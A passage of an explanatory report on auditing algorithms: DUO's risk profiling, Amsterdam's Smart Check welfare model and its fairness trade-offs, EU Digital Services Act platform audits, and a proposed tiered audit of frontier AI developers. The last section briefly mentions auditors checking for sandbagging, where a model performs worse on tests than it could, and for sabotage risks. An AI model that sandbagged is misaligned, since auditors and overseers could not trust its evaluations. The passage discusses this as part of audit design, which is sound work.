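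PwC also applied the risk score to the randomly checked students, and the score missed 74% of those who were misusing the grant. So although DUO's visits had a high success rate, DUO never looked at many other cases of misuse.

DUO could have run these tests itself in 2014, when it already had the first random sample. It used the sample to estimate the amount of misuse but not to check the profile.

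PwC had declined to rule on the law, and Algorithm Audit had left the legal question open. In November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that DUO's selection of students had been discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because the agency had treated students differently without a sound justification.

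## Reviewing a system before it is used: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

DUO used its risk profile for eleven years before anyone compared the students' own origins. Amsterdam tried to make that kind of comparison before using its model. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, consulted experts and asked benefit recipients for their views. When it tried Smart Check on live applications in 2023, the model was biased again, but against different groups, and the city abandoned it.

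The most detailed accounts come from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the tests. The city gave the journalists its code and documents, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

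### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes doubtful ones to the city's investigators. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. An internal document projected that the city would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 people would avoid debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

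The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".

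A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, one member of the enforcement staff first checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and someone in another department made the final decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes unannounced, and payments could be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave the journalists figures showing that more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing.

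The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned mostly from people somebody had already suspected. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement, so the model could pick up investigators' biases.

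### Who approved the model and who objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and did a wider assessment of its use of AI. KPMG had earlier advised the city on the governance of algorithms.

Deloitte's contract was worth €35,000. Neither Deloitte's instructions nor a report on Smart Check appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Deloitte examined the code, the data or only the city's procedures, and whether its approval was a formal conclusion or advice. The lack of a public report does not show whether the work was good or poor.

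The Participation Council disagreed with these reviewers. Its 15 members, who included benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city on behalf of people on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, the city removed some variables, including age and others that could introduce bias. The council remained opposed, writing in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

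The city continued even though the council had asked it to stop. Its later guide to consulting residents, *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but does not mention that request. An auditor checking whether the city had consulted affected people would find meetings, comments and changes to the model, and would pass the control unless they also read the letter.

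Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to the plan in early 2023 because he thought it had "fundamental [and] unfixable problems". The elected city council learned about the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin the pilot.

### Four ways to count the same errors

Before the pilot, the city compared how well the model worked for different groups. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Its percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 people in each group:

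| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the application needed investigation | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, but it did not (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, although it needed investigation | 261 | 244 |
| Not flagged, and it did not need investigation | 393 | 226 |

An auditor can use these counts to calculate four measures, and all four describe the same model making the same decisions.

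| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many people in the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many did not need investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, how many does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those who did not need investigation, how many does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

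Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on three of the measures. The share flagged would also fail the 80% rule, since 34.58 ÷ 53.04 is 0.65. But the false discovery rate is higher for Dutch applicants, so a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be a mistake.

The measures disagree because, according to the city's labels, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigation. The model flagged more non-Dutch applicants, but a larger share of those flags were justified, so their false discovery rate was lower. However, only 403 in 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 530 in 1,000 Dutch applicants. The 177 mistaken flags fell on this smaller group, so each person in it had a higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

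Both percentages are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged. The figures are useful for comparing the measures, but they do not show how many ordinary applicants the model would have flagged.

### Why somebody has to choose

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

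Suppose the city had achieved this by reducing false positives among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000 and changed nothing else. The false positive share would be 13.7% in both groups, but the false positive rate would still be higher for non-Dutch applicants, at 34% (137 of 403) compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with a good application would be about a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant with one. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would fall to 28%, further from the Dutch rate of 40% than before.

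No adjustment could remove all of these differences. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same mistakes, but the first divides them by everyone in the group and the second only by people who did not need investigation. If the proportion of such people differs between groups, the two measures cannot both be equal across groups unless the model makes no false positives. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, since in this example three of the gaps shrink and only one grows. A more accurate model might narrow all four.

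A consultant can calculate the trade-offs between fairness measures, but the calculation can't determine which measure is right. An applicant who has done nothing wrong might care most about the false positive rate, which is their own risk of being flagged. An investigator might prefer equal false discovery rates, so that a flag is equally likely to be wrong in each group. Someone who considers even a justified investigation a burden might want the city to flag the same share of each group. The city had a reason for its choice, but so would these people, and a consultant has no special authority to decide between them.

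All the measures also depend on the city's labels. If staff were wrong about 50 of the 353 non-Dutch applicants whose flags they considered justified, the number of false positives would rise to 227 and the false discovery rate to 43%. Non-Dutch applicants would then be worse off on all four measures. An auditor could find these errors only by checking the original cases, since recalculating the percentages would reproduce them.

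### How the city corrected the first model

In May 2022, the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

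The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. They were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city could then judge Smart Check more fairly, by comparing it with the caseworkers who were the actual alternative rather than with a perfect process.

To correct the model, the city used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. A common method gives each case a weight that brings both groups to the overall rate of 50%:

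| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Did not need investigation | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict who needed investigation. A model trained on these data is less likely to use characteristics associated with nationality as warning signs. These numbers are invented, but the city changed its weights in the same directions.

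After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the earlier data, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and could identify applications for investigation better than staff. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains both claims and leaves out the pilot's results.

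The city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that parents caring for children full-time were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

De Zwart warned the city that bias could also go unnoticed in combinations of characteristics. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of migrant women, 10% of migrant men, 10% of Dutch women and 20% of Dutch men, and the four groups are equal in size. The average is 15% for migrants, Dutch people, women and men, so the model passes tests for bias by nationality and by sex. Yet migrant women are twice as likely as Dutch women to face a pointless investigation. Testing every combination soon leaves groups too small for reliable results.

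The city's difficulty reproducing its own analysis was another warning sign for an auditor. When it reran the analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. Some results for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considered the conclusions substantively the same, but it is hard for a city to show what a test proved if it cannot reproduce the test.

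### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The register entry says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often.

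The training data probably explain the excess flags, because they made the model greatly overestimate how common problems were in ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Correcting for nationality in one set of cases may have overcorrected in another set with different applicants. The reversal may also be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A longer pilot would have produced clearer results, but it would have put more people through pointless investigations.

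The accounts conflict on whether caseworkers also reviewed the applications in the pilot. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center says that a person looked at each one, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process and left the city with no direct comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' earlier results, and any change in who applied for welfare would have affected that comparison.

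Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project in addition to Deloitte's fee.

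### What the earlier reviews could not see

The reviewers approved the project before the pilot took place, when some of the later problems did not yet exist, so those problems are not evidence that the reviewers were careless. The main lesson for an auditor is that a good result on old cases is weak evidence of how a model will perform on new ones, especially after a developer has adjusted the model to produce that result.

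The reviewers could have obtained better evidence before the pilot, though. They could have compared the 50% in the training data with the 7% that caseworkers flagged and asked how the difference would affect the number of flags. They could also have asked the city to run the corrected model on new applications for a few months without acting on its scores. Staff could then have checked the flagged applications on paper, as they had for the first model, along with a random sample of the others. Like DUO's random checks, the sample would have let them estimate how many problems the model missed.

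The city had also written instructions and planned training to stop its employees from trusting the model too much, but a silent trial would not show whether these worked or how an investigation affects an applicant who is waiting for money. An auditor has to follow live cases to learn either, so approval before a system is used should be provisional and have an expiry date.

That kind of follow-up is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audited a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions, notes that there is still little evidence about how public bodies' AI systems behave once in use.

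### Did the process work?

There is a good case that Amsterdam's review worked. The city decided in advance what it would measure, tried the model on a limited number of people, and stopped when it found a problem. Many public bodies have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam also released enough material for journalists to find a bias against parents that the city had missed.

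This is a stronger argument for the pilot than for the reviews that came before it. The data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte had all approved a project that then failed on both accuracy and fairness. The pilot exposed those failures by testing the model on real applicants, some of whom faced investigations they should not have. A politician had to act on the result because the project's own team wanted to continue.

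The other reading starts from the Participation Council's letter. The council wrote it two months before the city discovered bias in the first model, so it did not depend on any test result. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said possible discrimination was one reason the council opposed the model. But the council's main argument was that the city should not use such a model on people on welfare at all. An auditor could not have answered that argument by showing that every group had the same false positive share.

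The argument about proportion seems to have received too little scrutiny. By the council's figure, about 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and the city wanted an algorithm to score all 1,000 people to help find them. The city answered that caseworkers already checked all 1,000 and flagged about 70. It was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. If Smart Check had reduced the number of investigations as planned, claimants might have been better off with it. De Zwart replied that the city was solving the wrong problem, and suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

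Courts sometimes rule on whether a system should exist. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes a 2020 case in which a court in The Hague rejected the law behind a national fraud detection system because the legislation did not fairly balance detecting fraud with protecting privacy. The judgment did not depend on comparing error rates.

Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair either, because Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

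Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, an unfinished draft of a 2024 letter to the city council, lists the safeguards in the human process. A second person checks every decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how staff had treated people. It did not sort them further, and since 2020 only four had the word "discrimination" in their description. None of this measures how often caseworkers wrongly flag people from each group, although the city had measured this for Smart Check.

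The second reading is more convincing on who should have decided, and when. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that Amsterdam's audit office found in 2023 that the city's executive was leaving hard decisions about whether to use certain algorithms to others, although these were political choices. Smart Check prompted that finding. The office also judged that the city's framework for managing algorithms adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks, so a fairly thorough framework could still leave this gap.

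In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive accepted the criticism. It promised to approve high-risk algorithms itself, which means that a politician has to decide whether the city should use such an algorithm at all. It also promised to discuss with the elected council how to exclude bias as far as possible, which is still a question of how to make an algorithm fair.

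Claimants have gained less. The Participation Council no longer exists. An ordinance from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) allows a new council of benefit recipients and their organisations to advise the executive on welfare, whether or not the executive asks, but the advice is not binding.

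## Auditing a whole company: online platforms and AI developers

Amsterdam's reviewers examined one model with one use. A social media company or an AI developer runs many models at once, changes them constantly and uses them to serve millions of people. An auditor of the whole company checks whether it has met its legal duties, or kept its own promises, in everything it runs.

The people affected are harder to find in a company-wide audit than in a welfare case. A household that gets a pointless visit has a case file, so an auditor can count false positives. Nobody sends a decision letter or records an error when a teenager's feed fills with videos about self-harm. Partly for this reason, company-wide audits tend to test whether a company assessed and responded to a risk, and seldom count the people harmed.

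An auditor can also be right about one part of a company and mislead readers about the rest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most advanced AI, call this an abstraction error. It can happen in several ways:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product while a riskier version runs elsewhere, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.
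- The model stays the same, but after the audit the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software splits the task into steps.
- The public product is secure, but the files that contain the trained model are not, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

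HireVue's publicity about ORCAA's audit made the first of these errors.

### The yearly audit of very large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, about 45 million people. The European Commission designates these services, and in August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Platforms designated in 2024 had their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's first audit report will probably appear in 2027.

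The companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and reduce the risks they find. According to the European Ombudsman, these include illegal content, disinformation, and harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors. At least once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the companies have met these duties and many smaller ones, such as telling users why a post was removed.

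The auditor has to reach reasonable assurance. Under the European Commission's rules, the auditor first analyses the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion, then designs tests to match that risk, draws a conclusion on each duty and gives an overall opinion. Each audit period must begin no later than the end of the previous one, so a company cannot leave a bad quarter unaudited.

| Conclusion on a duty | When the auditor gives it |
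|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or used criteria that differ from the company's own benchmarks |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

Under the rules' wording on benchmarks, which Holistic AI reproduces in its guide, the company plays a large part in setting the audit criteria. It interprets each duty and proposes a benchmark for it. An auditor can choose a different benchmark, but must then attach a comment even if the company passes.

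A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks 75 duties and each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, roughly the average in 2025. If failures were independent, the chance of no negative conclusions would be 0.94^75, or about 1%. Failures tend to cluster, so some companies do receive no negative conclusions, but a negative overall opinion is still very likely. That opinion doesn't show whether the company sent an email late or failed to protect children.

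EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*). EY's clients included Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. Deloitte audited Booking.com and KPMG audited AliExpress. FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four, audited X (formerly Twitter).

### One duty through two audits of X

Article 34(2) of the Act requires a platform to examine how its recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees), content moderation, advertising and use of data influence the risks of its service.

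FTI tested this duty in the first round. Its report, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024), took the criterion from the Act, so X's risk assessment had to address each of those factors. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of all of them. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but failed to produce it. X also had a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", which leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, while FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risk.

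FTI gave a negative conclusion on both this duty and the duty to reduce risks, and no other auditor in that round did so on either. But FTI's finding was about X's analysis, so a platform that wrote a thorough analysis could pass the same test while its feed harmed people.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was already investigating it, that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired another accounting firm, BDO, for the second round.

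BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) follows ISAE 3000 and covers August 2024 to June 2025. Platforms have a simple duty to give public authorities a single point of contact. To test this, BDO copied the criterion from the Act, asked X about it and confirmed that X had posted a link.

BDO ran no tests for Article 34(2). It explained that the Commission had opened proceedings against X without giving BDO documents that set out the Commission's reasons, so BDO could not identify every relevant risk or design suitable tests. BDO left ten duties untested for this reason, including the assessment and reduction of systemic risks, the ban on deceptive design and the public archive of advertisements.

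In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including by keeping an archive that lacked essential information and was hard to access. Regardless of the Commission's reasons, BDO could itself have searched the archive and reported what was missing.

BDO counts 75 duties, ten of which it did not test. For another 14, X reported that no relevant case had come up, so BDO examined the design of X's procedures but did not test how they worked in practice. These 14 include the duties to suspend users who often post plainly illegal content or file baseless reports. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such users in ten months, and an auditor could check by searching for accounts with many removed posts. BDO gave the remaining 51 duties a positive conclusion, with or without comments.

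BDO's overall opinion was "Negative", although it had not given a negative conclusion on any single duty. A reader who saw only the word "Negative" would reasonably assume that BDO had found X breaking the rules. Without the ten untested duties, the opinion would have been "Positive with comments". The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced a similar problem that year and gave no overall opinion.

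BDO wrote the report for X, the Commission and the national regulator, but accepts responsibility only to X. X must publish the report within three months of receiving it, redacted where necessary. BDO adopted the report on 1 September 2025 and X published it in late November, when the conduct it covered was between five and 15 months old.

### Results across three rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it is not neutral, but its figures are the most detailed available. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, an adult webcam site, received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

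Conclusions on individual duties improved, with negative ones falling from 11% to 6% and positive ones rising from 72% to 79%. Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies had a year to correct mistakes. But the percentages for the three types of conclusion add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. When X changed auditors from FTI to BDO, several negative conclusions disappeared from the statistics without X having to change anything.

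The results for single duties are more informative. These are the second-round figures:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what was decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
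| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |

Auditors were strictest about notifications, which they can check against timestamps and templates. They mostly passed the company with comments on systemic risks, where the Act is vaguer and the possible harm is greater.

In the first round, up to a quarter of the conclusions on some recommender-system duties were negative. In the second round, none were. KPMG notes that auditors tested compliance directly as well as relying on companies' controls. But the main duties are to describe in plain language how the system ranks content and to offer a feed that does not use profiling, and an auditor can test both directly without learning what the system shows a 14-year-old.

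The scores don't reliably show which services are safe. In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion. A year later it had the highest share of negative conclusions, above even Stripchat, an adult site that few parents would consider safer for a child. Wikipedia's auditor had judged whole articles of the Act at once, and KPMG counted each verdict against every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times.

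*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first documents from the third round on 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. Pornhub had again refused to check the age of all its users, arguing that checks would send people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found for the second year running that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. An auditor can therefore reach a clear judgement on a vague duty, although FTI's findings had not yet changed Pornhub's policy.

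Companies' risk assessments now give more space to generative AI. Google added the risks of people using AI while thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating X over images made with its own chatbot, Grok. An auditor who checked only whether X had covered the topic could miss how little attention it gave to images made with Grok.

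### The researchers' objections and the auditors' replies

Albert's main objection is that auditors reduced the systemic risk duties to paperwork. For example, a platform must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment, but did not identify any feature that should already have had one.

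DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that auditors failed to set proper criteria, did little testing and were surprisingly reluctant to form opinions on recommender systems. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* objects that platforms and auditors developed their own definitions and methods, so readers cannot compare one company's result with another's. Solarova and Pecher (2026) reviewed reports on recommender systems, profiling of minors and advertising that uses sensitive data, and point out that little is known about how well the audits check what algorithms do.

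An auditor could test a recommender system directly by opening 200 accounts registered to 14-year-olds, watching every dieting video to the end on half of them and skipping those videos on the other half. After an hour, the auditor would count the dieting videos recommended to each group. This would provide evidence about the feed itself, although the accounts would not behave exactly like real teenagers and the result would hold only until the company changed the software. The policy research group interface has proposed a structured audit of recommender systems that involves people from outside the company and ends in a report others can reproduce.

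Auditors can partly answer the criticism about vagueness. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the Act's broad and subjective wording, and asks for more guidance. BDO warns that different acceptable methods can produce materially different measurements. There is no agreed limit on how much harm a platform may cause, and a firm that set its own could expect a dispute with its client. FTI's judgement on Pornhub suggests that such a dispute is sometimes worth having.

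The auditors' other reply is to withhold a conclusion on duties the Commission is already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised its members to do this in many cases. The group says the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

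The evidence argument is a good reason to withhold a positive conclusion, but a much weaker reason to withhold a negative one, because an auditor can report that a required analysis is missing without seeing the Commission's files. It is an even weaker reason not to test. ISAE 3000 requires auditors who find signs of a material problem to do more work, and a formal investigation is a fairly strong sign. Under the industry's approach, auditors stop work where suspicion is greatest, and appeals could keep them from resuming for years.

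By December 2025, Albert wrote, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions in this way. The Commission also refused a journalist access to X's risk assessment without examining the document individually, and the Ombudsman criticised it for this in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Commission is now collecting feedback for an evaluation of the Act, which would be an opportunity to change the audit rules.

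### A proposal for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with access to non-public information to examine developers of "frontier" AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would look at a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against laws, industry standards and its own policies.

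In December 2025, most outside evaluators reportedly had only the access of an ordinary user. They worked under confidential contracts, mostly tested what models could do, and often could not repeat the work after an update.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents |
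| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; test results picked to look good | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
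| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of how it works. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, compares written rules with actual decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, when a model performs worse in a test than it could. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They say that METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

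The levels improve on limited assurance under ISAE 3000, which can rest on almost any amount of work. A reader who knows that an audit was at AAL-1 knows roughly how long it took, what the auditor saw and what could have gone unnoticed. But the level describes confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The company's marketing may mention the level and leave out the conclusion.

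The independence rules address the problem that X's change of auditor exposed. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient firm, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the PCAOB oversees auditors of American companies. These rules are stricter than those for platform audits, but they are only recommendations.

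Each report would state the scope, the level, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. It would also list the conditions under which the findings hold, and a finding would lapse once its conditions no longer held. A finding about the benefits agency's old model, for example, would have lapsed when the agency retrained it in January. The board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. The public might get a summary or a redacted version, after the company had a chance to correct factual errors and perhaps fix problems. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing the details of a security hole would help attackers. But readers would depend on the auditor to make sure the summary included the worst findings.

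Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1. They know the practical difficulties well and would also gain from a larger market for audits.

### What six companies promised the White House

The AI companies' main promise in the United States is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was also considering making the framework binding.

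The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan lists them:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
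| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor could use that month to plan or to help improve the standards, though helping to write them would create a self-review threat. Platform auditors start from duties that a legislature wrote, but these standards are internal, so an auditor could find that a company had followed them without judging whether they were strict enough.

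None of the six appears to have named its auditor by 6 December. The listed commitment is only to hire one, without specifying which risks the auditor will examine, the level of assurance, what access the auditor will have or whether anyone outside the company will see a report. Anthropic already has Accenture's evaluators inside the company, but it is unclear whether their work would count. A company could meet the deadline with an AAL-2 audit, a management system certificate or a short advisory contract.

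### Which harms fall inside the audit

Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They checked this list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm.

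That is a useful check, but such a database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The four definitions do not mention discrimination. If a frontier model ranked job applicants unfairly, that might count as unintended behaviour, but an auditor looking mainly for cyberattacks and stolen models could easily leave it out.

| Harm | Yearly audit of a large platform | Proposed audit of an AI developer |
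|---|---|---|
| A platform ignores a report of illegal content | Inside, and auditors can test it from records | Outside |
| A feed steers a teenager towards harmful videos | Inside, but auditors mostly check the company's own risk assessment | Outside, unless the developer's AI runs the feed |
| Criminals run scam advertisements | Inside, with the same weakness | Inside if they used the developer's AI |
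| A user becomes dependent on a chatbot | Possibly inside for ChatGPT, once its audits begin | Inside |
| An agency uses a model that treats groups unequally | Outside | Not named in the definitions |
| People lose skills because they rely on AI | Not a named risk | Expressly outside, though the proposal does not oppose other audits of it |

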